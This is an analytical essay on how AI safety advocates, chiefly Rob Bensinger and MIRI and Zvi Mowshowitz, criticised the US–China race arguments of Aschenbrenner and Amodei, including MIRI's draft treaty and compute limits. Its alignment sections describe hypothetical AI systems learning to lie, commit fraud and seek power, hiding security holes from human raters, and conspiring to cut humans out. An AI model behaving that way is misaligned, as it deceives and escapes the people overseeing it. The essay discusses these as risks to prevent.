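# How AI safety advocates objected to the race arguments in "Situational Awareness" and "Machines of Loving Grace"

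## What the two 2024 essays argued about China and the democracies

Two insiders of the American AI industry argued that the democracies should build superhuman AI before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) appeared in June, two months after OpenAI fired him. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) followed in October, when he was running Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Both men thought that such AI was dangerous and might be only a few years away. Many AI safety advocates, people who work or campaign to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, agreed about the timing and the danger but thought the conclusion about China was badly wrong.

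Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Kannegieter wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that such a system could automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Some people expect it to come soon after AGI, because AI systems as good as human researchers could take over AI research and build their own successors. The rapid rise in ability that would follow is called an intelligence explosion.

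Alignment means giving an AI system the goals and behaviour that its makers, or humanity, would want. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result may be loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. OpenAI itself has expressed this worry, writing that superintelligence could arrive this decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that the company had no solution for steering or controlling it.

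Aschenbrenner worked on that problem in OpenAI's Superalignment team. He had entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen. By his own account, which The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which it considered a leak. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI and published an essay of 165 pages and 50,000 words, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He dedicated it to Ilya Sutskever, his colleague on superalignment.

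Amodei was the more senior figure. He had been a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then worked at OpenAI, which he left to start Anthropic, as he discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, found the essay's optimism surprising from a scientist with a cautious, even gloomy, reputation.

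### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner spreads his argument over several chapters. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. AGI by 2027 is plausible.
2. AGI will do AI research, and within about a year this will produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage: a lead so large that rivals, including nuclear powers, could not resist or deter its holder.
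4. China can compete, by building more power and data centres than the United States and by stealing American secrets.
5. A deal to hold back, struck between two countries running level, would be unstable.
6. So the United States must lead an alliance of democracies to superintelligence, through a government effort that he calls the Project.

Aschenbrenner arrives at his date by extending trend lines. He likens GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. The computing power behind such models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He adds a further gain from what he calls "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work on its own. If all of this continues, he expects another jump as large as the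 one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. He allows that people who trusted these trends in the past may be wrong about the next few years.

"Situational Awareness" estimates that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which comes to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, over a decade. In the intelligence explosion it describes, hundreds of millions of AGIs working on AI research might make that much progress in a year or less.

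For the military step, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he turns to the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about the same number of troops and tanks, but its technology was twenty to thirty years ahead: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights. The ground war took a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Now suppose that superintelligence gets through a century of military progress in a decade. Each calendar year is then worth ten of the old kind, and a lead of two or three years equals the gap between the coalition and Iraq. (Aschenbrenner actually expects the century to take less than a decade, which would make the gap wider.)

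Aschenbrenner thinks a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect the weaker side from this sort of defeat. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The leader could then disarm its rival without taking serious casualties, which no nuclear power can do to another today. He adds that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of months might be enough, since months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, which might be able to shut down an enemy's military by hacking alone. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down, but argues that a decisive military advantage doesn't require godlike technology,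 citing the Gulf War.

There is a race only if China can compete. Aschenbrenner concedes that in mid-2024 Chinese models at best matched second-tier American ones, and that China had not yet made an all-out effort. He expects one once the Chinese Communist Party understands what AGI means for national power. He compares dismissing China to dismissing Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and Google had not yet concentrated on AI.

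Aschenbrenner's hardware argument in "Situational Awareness" is mostly about electricity. China seemed able to make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though Huawei's version gave perhaps a half or a third of the performance per dollar. He thinks China could pay the difference. Power is the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and the trillion-dollar cluster he expects by the end of the decade would need about 100 gigawatts. In ten years China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown and new projects were held up in environmental review.

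American algorithms might offset this. Aschenbrenner thinks that within a few years they could be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But that advantage depends on secrecy, and he considers security at the American laboratories so poor that China could steal the algorithms more or less at will. The essential recipe for a model could be explained in a one-hour phone call. Stealing the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, would be even more useful. With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could launch its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens the party and stifle it with regulation, but he would not count on either.

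He also has to show that a Chinese victory would be terrible, and he argues this mainly from what superintelligence would do for dictators. Past dictatorships ended because generals staged coups, crowds rebelled or rulers lost control. An army and police force of obedient robots would never turn on the ruler, and AI systems with near-perfect lie detection could check each citizen for dissent. Such a regime might last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner cites the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the camps for a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong, though he says that he does not know its intentions and that it might behave responsibly. He writes that he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes, so his case does not rest on American values being superior.

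### The treaty that he rules out

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He discusses the natural alternative to racing, an agreement between the United States and China to stop or at least slow down, in one paragraph of fewer than 200 words and a footnote.

Aschenbrenner argues briefly that an AI treaty would be unstable. Two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also understand that the winner would gain military predominance, so each would be tempted to cheat and would know that the other was too. A footnote explains why he expects this to go worse than nuclear arms control did. In the 1980s the Americans and the Soviets cut their arsenals a great deal but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little, because the other could still destroy it. A world with no nuclear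 weapons would be far more fragile, because a cheat with a small secret arsenal could dominate everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would be fragile in the same way, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a secret crash programme promises an enormous advantage. Rapid technical change would make the treaty even less stable, as he thinks it did the naval limits after the First World War. He also asks how the climate treaties have gone, on what he regards as a much easier problem.

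Aschenbrenner's claim applies only to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence. He considers the odds of a good enough deal in that phase slim but not zero, and he wants a deal later, once one side has clearly won.

### Why he counts a lead as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner's second reason for wanting the lead is addressed to people who worry about loss of control, a worry he shares. His chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies were using to align their models in 2024. The system tries things, people rate the results, and training reinforces whatever they rated well. This works as long as the raters can judge the results. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, the rater can't tell whether the code contains a hidden security hole, so training has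 no basis for reinforcing or punishing what the system did.

Aschenbrenner writes that an AI system trained over long periods to run a business and make money may learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power, because those things can work. In the extreme case, he writes, a civilisation of superintelligences might conspire to cut humans out, suddenly or gradually. He expects armies to depend on these systems by then.

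He nevertheless insists that he is "not a doomer". He thinks alignment is solvable and misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest AI risk; he is more afraid of the new weapons AI would make possible. His plan is to muddle through. Researchers would use several partial methods to align systems somewhat smarter than people, check whether those systems can be trusted, and then use them to align smarter ones. He fears the pace of an intelligence explosion, which might take less than a year to move the world from systems on which human feedback works well to systems on which it fails completely. The first serious failure might already be a catastrophe.

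Aschenbrenner argues that the people in charge may need to stop and check, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by using a large share of computing power for alignment research instead of making the systems more capable. Whether a country can do this and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. A six-month delay would leave the United States eighteen months ahead if it began with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it began with a two-month lead, and he thinks months may be decisive. In a close race, he expects that the Americans would almost certainly not delay, for fear of the other side's intelligence explosion, and that even a narrow win might be pyrrhic.

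Anything that widens the American lead, such as export controls, better security or more power stations, therefore also widens the margin for safety. This is probably the cleverest part of the essay, since it gives someone who cares only about alignment a reason to want America far ahead. It also explains his obsession with security. If China steals the weights, the lead is gone, and American caution protects nobody from what China does with its copy.

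### The Project

Whoever holds the lead must be able to keep it and, when necessary, use it to slow down. Competing private companies cannot easily do that, because any that slowed down would fall behind the rest. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government, Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. This need not mean outright nationalisation. He thinks the relationship might look like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing.

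Aschenbrenner says that his main claim, that the government will take a leading role in building AGI, is a forecast, and that he does not generally favour government intervention. His model is the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid until, within weeks, the country shut down and Congress spent more than a tenth of national income. But he also gives reasons for wanting the Project, his name for the government effort. He thinks only the intelligence agencies could protect the laboratories from the full force of Chinese espionage. He also argues that a chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, since nobody would let one command the arsenal itself. He imagines a case in which the alignment measurements are ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle the matter, but a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is not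 confident that a government would handle this well, and he expects Washington to be late and clumsy, as it was at the start of the atomic bomb project. He leaves open whether the Project would be good, but thinks start-ups would be worse. Since he regards the government's entry as inevitable, he would rather it came early, with a couple of years to tighten security and build a working organisation.

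"Situational Awareness" proposes two arrangements for countries other than the United States. Close allies would help build superintelligence, with Britain contributing DeepMind, Japan and South Korea the chip supply chain, and NATO members their industry. The essay's precedent is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. All other countries, including dictatorships, would be offered a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

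### Amodei's entente

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about disease, mental health and poverty. Its passage on rival states takes up only a few paragraphs of the fourth of its five main sections. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks through a computer, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

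In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to improve health almost as a matter of course, but he does not expect the same for peace or freedom. He argues that AI can help either side in a conflict, and that if anything it favours autocrats, who rely on propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls that American policymakers once wrongly believed trade would liberalise China. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies.

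Amodei proposes to achieve this through an "entente strategy", an idea he credits in a footnote to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing the AI supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) while offering to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy (the carrot). He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

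The two are meant to work together. As more countries accept the offer, the holdouts become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries are better off taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a superior opponent. If all goes well, the democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, an outcome Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

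Amodei then hopes for change within the autocracies. Democracies with the best AI could open channels of information that dictators lack the skill to block, and dissidents could carry an AI adviser as good at toppling them as Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. Healthier and better educated people might also want more say in how they live.

Amodei is tentative about nearly all of this. He calls the entente his "current guess" at the best approach and says it would be very difficult, requiring extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and threats. He thinks the triumph of democracy may not be likely. The whole essay describes a world in which everything goes right.

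### Where the two essays part

Both plans put democracies ahead, pair force with an offer to share, and draw on the same nuclear precedent. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats them as versions of the thesis that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Amodei's wording is milder. He asks for robust superiority and does not discuss disarming a nuclear power. He also expects less from AI that improves AI. In a footnote, he writes that it will probably happen but that experiments, factories and institutions will limit its effects. This suggests that a lead of a few months would matter less on his view than on Aschenbrenner's, though Amodei does not draw that conclusion himself.

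Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about who should lead. Aschenbrenner wants the American government to command a single effort that merges the AI companies and includes allies. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, describes a coalition in which private firms and democratic governments cooperate closely, and he does not propose a merger or a Manhattan Project.

The two essays propose different offers to China. Aschenbrenner would make his once it is clear that the United States will win, partly because China might otherwise try to sabotage or bomb American data centres while it still could. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs. It seems the Communist Party could go on ruling at home. Amodei gives no such guarantee. His proposed coalition exists partly to promote democracy, and he hopes that free information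 will weaken authoritarian governments from within. A Chinese leader might well prefer Aschenbrenner's terms, even though he writes more harshly about the party.

The essays differ most on loss of control. Aschenbrenner gives it a chapter and bases the need for a long lead partly on it. Amodei deliberately leaves most of it out. He says at the start that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, and that Anthropic will keep talking mainly about risks. He
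returned to them in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. But in the entente passage he assumes that AI systems will do what the coalition wants. He notes in passing that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He does not say how large a lead the democracies would need to get alignment right, or whether they should ever use part of it to slow down.

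## Rob Bensinger's reply: a worldwide ban instead of an American lead

Rob Bensinger replied to Aschenbrenner on Twitter on 6 June 2024, within days of the essay's publication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems. He agreed with much of what Aschenbrenner wrote. Both men expected superintelligence in something like five or fifteen years rather than fifty, and Bensinger was glad to see someone write about the danger without softening it. But he thought the country that won the race would destroy itself and everyone else.

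Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagree about alignment. Aschenbrenner expects muddling through to work, though he calls it "in some sense a terrible plan". Bensinger considers controllable superintelligence far more speculative than superintelligence itself. He compares superintelligence to a doomsday device and argues that once anyone starts building it, a fatal mistake is only a matter of time. He summarized this as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which became the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. If Bensinger is right, Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety work also fails, because a two-year lead is too short to solve a problem that takes decades.

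Bensinger was speaking for himself, but his employer, MIRI, agreed with him. He writes on his forum profile that his posts are his own views unless he indicates otherwise, though he and MIRI "agree about an awful lot". In *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a colleague who had just joined MIRI called the reply representative of the typical MIRI view, and MIRI listed it among the updates in its newsletter that month.

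### What he asked of Washington

Bensinger asked the US government for two things:

1. It should lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until the world is in a radically different position.
2. If important parties are not yet convinced, it should restrict frontier development to a small number of computing clusters under uniform monitoring, with the same treatment for every signatory country and no exemption for any government.

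The restricted clusters would serve as an off switch. Customers could still rent chips in them and adapt a free model, but governments would know where the dangerous work was happening and could stop it once enough of them wanted to. Bensinger did not want the clusters to become a single national or international AGI project.

Bensinger argued that a worldwide ban was not an eccentric idea, since three of the most cited AI scientists and the three leading laboratories had publicly acknowledged a risk of human extinction. Their 2023 statement called reducing this risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, the statement did not call for a ban, and the laboratories continued to develop AI.

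### Which plan asks more of governments

One commenter defended Aschenbrenner's approach, arguing that it is wildly improbable that all the relevant governments could be convinced of a high risk firmly enough to take decisive action together, and that a plan that begins with getting everyone to agree is usually a bad plan. The commenter thought it was less improbable, though still improbable, that institutions could be made somewhat more sensitive to risk and prepared to deal with the technical problems, and said that work on a ban takes effort away from this. The commenter added that a ban would be fragile, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and even a small loss of will could quickly lead to catastrophe.

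Bensinger replied that Aschenbrenner's plan looked much less workable than a ban, for three reasons. First, it requires a bureaucracy to perform almost perfectly. Officials would have to oversee the invention of several new fields and the solution of many poorly understood problems, possibly within weeks or months, which he likened to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. Second, the plan depends on various guesses about the world being correct. If superintelligence took much less computing power than Aschenbrenner expects, the United States could do everything he wants and still be unable to monopolise it or keep a long enough lead. Third, governments already know how to ban things. They prohibit things all the time, copy each other's laws, and overreact to frightening new technologies, which a ban might require.

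Bensinger's argument about competence is strong. A president doesn't need to know how to make superintelligence safe to decide that nobody should build it. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a president who understands the danger well enough to organise a solution, and who then chooses to build it anyway. In Aschenbrenner's own scenario, the Project might have only weeks to decide whether it can trust a new system's advice about aligning the next one. Bensinger doubts that any system will be both clever enough to help much and limited enough to be safe. Even if one exists, someone has to check its answers.

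But this doesn't settle the objection. Aschenbrenner's plan needs one government to perform extraordinarily well, while Bensinger's needs every government that matters to agree to a ban and then carry it out with fairly ordinary competence, possibly for decades. The race may well be harder to carry out than the ban, but the commenter doubted whether anyone could get the ban adopted.

Another commenter put numbers on that doubt. Officials who think superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone may still build it, because in the other 80 percent of cases a rival who built it first would control the future. He called this a basic prisoner's dilemma. Bensinger replied to this line of argument that officials who dismiss a real danger would ruin Aschenbrenner's plan too. That's true, but officials can take a 20 percent risk seriously and still prefer to build superintelligence themselves.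 Bensinger's case seems to require governments to share his worry and also something close to his confidence in doom.

MIRI has since tried to argue from a weaker premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, since the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument is better at showing what governments should do than at predicting what they will do, because a regulator who refuses to license a reactor does not have to worry that China will dominate the world by running it instead. MIRI's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which discusses reluctant countries directly, returns to the stronger premise that the technology would kill everyone,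 and argues that a government that understood this would have no reason to rush ahead.

Bensinger's point about computing power also counts against his own plan. If superintelligence turns out to need little computing power, inspectors can't easily find it, just as the United States can't monopolise it. One commenter predicted that blocking the use of huge clusters would push researchers towards algorithms that run on modest hardware, and that the result might look more like the war on drugs than like nuclear non-proliferation. Bensinger agreed that researchers would be pushed in that direction. He did not think a pause was a permanent solution, but with luck and well-designed laws it might give people "quite a few decades" to work on alignment and on enhancing human intelligence.

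MIRI's own *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway. A nuclear treaty can tolerate four exceptions, but MIRI thinks that one superintelligence, built by any country outside the agreement, would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. A ban therefore needs less precision than Aschenbrenner's plan in one respect, because governments can survive forbidding far too much, but they must never forbid even slightly too little.

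### From a Twitter post to a draft treaty

Some commenters who favoured international coordination complained that its advocates rarely described what it would involve. One wanted to know who would run the institutions, how they would be funded, and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed. He suggested starting from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposals for international control of atomic energy. Another thought the United States should first regulate its own AI companies, because Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why the Americans wanted a halt while American companies carried on.

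MIRI took more than a year to give a detailed answer. Members of Congress had also been asking for concrete proposals, according to MIRI. Aaron Scher of its technical governance team presented an early version in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and MIRI published a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The draft proposed an International Superintelligence Agency, funded by contributions on a scale derived from the United Nations'. A fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council, would oversee the agency and could order a short-notice inspection by simple majority.

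In November 2025 Scher and his colleagues replaced this with a plan in which only the United States and China would sit on the council at first. Each would rely heavily on its own intelligence services to check on the other. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules. Scher and his colleagues say that starting with two countries reflects who has power over AI, and that fewer parties can respond faster.

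Under the new design, each side has a veto, which answers the commenter's question about disagreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council decides by unanimous consensus and approves inspections, among other tasks. So it seems that China or the United States could block an inspection of itself, though the other could still investigate with its own spies and satellites. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the council's approval. Neither government would be likely to accept less control. Still, a deadlock would be serious, because the limits would have to keep changing.

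### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

MIRI measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Under the proposed agreement, inspectors would monitor any run above 10²² FLOP, and governments would prohibit any above 10²⁴. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, so the agreement would forbid training a new model with even a tenth as much computing, though people could keep using existing models.

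The hardware limits are meant to make those ceilings enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, running continuously at their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

Better algorithms would undermine all of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold ability constant, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after about four years inspectors would need to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the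 same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

That is why the agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training, on better AI chips, and on anything that would make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about them. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Someone would still have to decide which research to restrict, and a member of the MIRI team admitted in a discussion of the draft that they did not have good answers yet. This part of the ban seems to need the kind of technical judgement that Bensinger hoped to avoid.

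Secret projects would remain a danger under a worldwide ban. MIRI addressed covert work inside member countries the day after releasing the report, and its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) covers hidden training spread over several sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras at once, but they would need access to the data centres. One defender of MIRI's approach argued that a halt would make secret projects rarer by depriving them of resources, but conceded that a badly designed halt might make it more likely that one of them would win. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, which is very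 close to the instability that Aschenbrenner predicted.

### How critics received the draft

Some readers disputed the numbers. One calculated that sixteen H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training run then known, and proposed a limit of sixty-four. MIRI replied that it was trying to prevent runs much smaller than that one. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous system.

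Others asked why a superpower would sign. Under the agreement, the United States would lose its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence. Members could also impose sanctions on outsiders and, as a last resort, attack facilities where someone was building superintelligence. One commenter found the claim to authority over non-members politically absurd. A member of the MIRI team answered that the agreement assumes leaders who are already frightened, and that countries outside it might lose access to AI chips altogether. He had little confidence in these withdrawal terms.

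An older objection to any global pause, which also appears in *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that institutions strong enough to enforce one would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it has less force for anyone who thinks it is decades away.

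Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose to build up to it. In MIRI's sequence, the United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The early steps closely resemble the modest institutional steering that Bensinger's first critic preferred, so someone who thinks a ban is hopeless could still support them.

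The most substantial criticism came from people who also wanted the United States and China to stop racing. Supporters of a rival proposal, "Plan A", wanted the two countries to develop AI slowly under joint control, using the strongest systems that people could still control to do alignment research. One of them reported that long halts often broke down in war games, and argued that MIRI's research restrictions would slow the work that might make superintelligence safe. A defender of the halt replied that researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power when they needed it. He also pointed out that the two plans initially require nearly the same controls. They differ over what to do once those controls exist. That choice depends on whether an AI system can be capable enough to solve alignment before it is too dangerous to use, which Bensinger had doubted from the start.

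## Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis: which premises the case for racing depends on

Bensinger disagreed with Aschenbrenner mainly about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also disagreed with Aschenbrenner about alignment, but he went further and examined what would follow if each premise of the argument were false. Aschenbrenner read a draft before Mowshowitz published the analysis in June 2024. After some discussion, Mowshowitz found that they were much closer on many points than he had realised.

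Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner agreed most firmly about security. Mowshowitz was about 95 percent sure that the American labs could not keep out a determined government, and he wanted this fixed whether or not the rest of the argument was right. He also mostly accepted Aschenbrenner's claims about electric power, provided that the way to AGI is to scale up current methods quickly. Both thought that everyone loses if anyone pushes ahead without properly solving alignment, and that this is what happens by default. Aschenbrenner can believe this and still say he is not a doomer, because he expects his plan to change the default.

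Mowshowitz warned that the plan was easy to misread as "the race is inevitable, so America should do everything in its power to win", and Aschenbrenner confirmed to him that this was not his argument. Aschenbrenner was arguing that a close race would almost certainly end badly, and that government control of the American effort was the only way to avoid one. Mowshowitz accepted most of the steps in this argument, but said he didn't know whether only government control could avoid a race, and that this was the question. He still thought it was a mistake for the leading laboratories to go faster. Better security and more power stations would be necessary to change his mind, but not sufficient.

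### What follows if a premise is false

Mowshowitz sorted the argument's claims into five groups: capability trends, alignment, power, security and national conflict. The last group contains several premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true. He does not state every answer in the right-hand column, but the answers follow from what he says about the consequences.

| Premise | What changes if it is false | Does racing still follow? |
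|---|---|---|
| Current trends lead to AGI and soon afterwards to superintelligence | AI still matters for growth and defence, but nobody needs a trillion-dollar cluster in a hurry | No |
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem | The winner probably loses control, unless governments notice in time and stop | No |
| Electric power limits the largest clusters | China loses its best advantage, and better chips keep America ahead even if China steals many secrets | Much less need for it |
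| China can steal the laboratories' work | The lead is safer, and the government can wait longer before stepping in | Less urgently |
| A lead in superintelligence is militarily decisive | Coming second is survivable | No |
| A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one | The right policy changes, but the two governments would probably compete anyway | As a forecast, not as advice |
| China is a serious competitor | America can afford a much larger safety margin | Less urgently |
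| China will agree to a deal only if America is overwhelmingly ahead | Negotiating becomes the better option | No |

Nearly all of the case for racing depends on the first row. Mowshowitz thought it hardly mattered whether AGI came in 2027 or 2029, but that most of the argument was moot if it was not coming soon. He gave an 85 percent chance that the measured trends would continue until they hit physical limits, but only about 50 percent that they would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expected. The scale from preschooler to AI researcher is much more speculative than measurements of computing power, and Mowshowitz said he held his 50 percent estimate very lightly.

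Mowshowitz found the military advantage much more plausible. Sam Harsimony, one of the critics he quotes, argued that rivals would catch up, that a few years was too short to build the necessary weapons, and that disabling a nuclear arsenal in time was unrealistic. Mowshowitz sided with Aschenbrenner. He thought that if superintelligence is real, a lead of a few months was 90 percent likely to be enough.

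Aschenbrenner cites Chinese spying to show that the race could be close, but poor security also weakens the case for hurrying. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a companion piece, Mowshowitz points out that improving the software faster is pointless as long as China can steal the weights, since China gets the improvements too. Building data centres faster would still help. Aschenbrenner also wants to lock down the laboratories, so this objection counts less against him than against anyone who cites him as a reason for speed.

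Mowshowitz strongly preferred an American victory to a Chinese one, but he saw only about a 25 percent chance that a future shaped by China would be actively dystopian when an American one would not. He thought much of the harm dictators do comes from scarcity and fear of losing power, both of which superintelligence would remove. One commenter agreed that repression was a means of keeping control. Another replied that this assumes Chinese leaders are like us, when they really want status and power and their ideology is mostly for show. Aschenbrenner also thought a dictator with superintelligence would have nothing to fear from his subjects, but he found that terrifying. I don't see how anyone could be confident about this, and Mowshowitz wasn't. His main reply was that a future in which everyone loses would be far worse than either country winning.

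Mowshowitz also doubted that the United States would handle alignment responsibly. He gave a 70 percent chance that it would be more responsible than China, but at most a 30 percent chance that the difference would be big enough for him to call American behaviour even plausibly responsible.

### How hard alignment is

Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that alignment is a technical problem with a technical solution. He described training the system and adding side constraints, such as not lying or committing fraud. Mowshowitz saw a 20 percent chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and a 5 percent chance that such constraints would be enough for superintelligence. He thought alignment involves many disciplines and has to be solved on the first try.

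Mowshowitz objected that side constraints presuppose a fixed list of bad things. There may be many ways to please human raters, and the system may have learned one that works as intended in training but not in a new situation. He also did not want to rely on AI systems to do the alignment research, which he called perhaps the worst possible task to hand over, because it involves nearly everything and can go wrong in so many ways.

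Mowshowitz also worries about what would happen after alignment succeeded. Aschenbrenner thinks that each political faction should have its own AI. Mowshowitz expects competing factions to hand more and more decisions to their AI systems, because any faction that insisted on human judgement would fall behind. People could then lose all control even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, and a long lead over China would not by itself prevent this.

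### The narrow band in which a lead helps

Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead improves safety requires alignment to be hard, but not too hard. Suppose that America would reach the dangerous stage two months ahead of China without a special effort, and two years ahead with one. The longer lead changes the outcome only if aligning the new systems takes more than two months and less than two years. If it takes one month, America took on the other risks of a race unnecessarily, and if it takes ten years, a two-year lead would still be too short.

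Greg Colbourn, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought it made no difference whether researchers had one or two months or twelve, because he considered superintelligence fundamentally uncontrollable.

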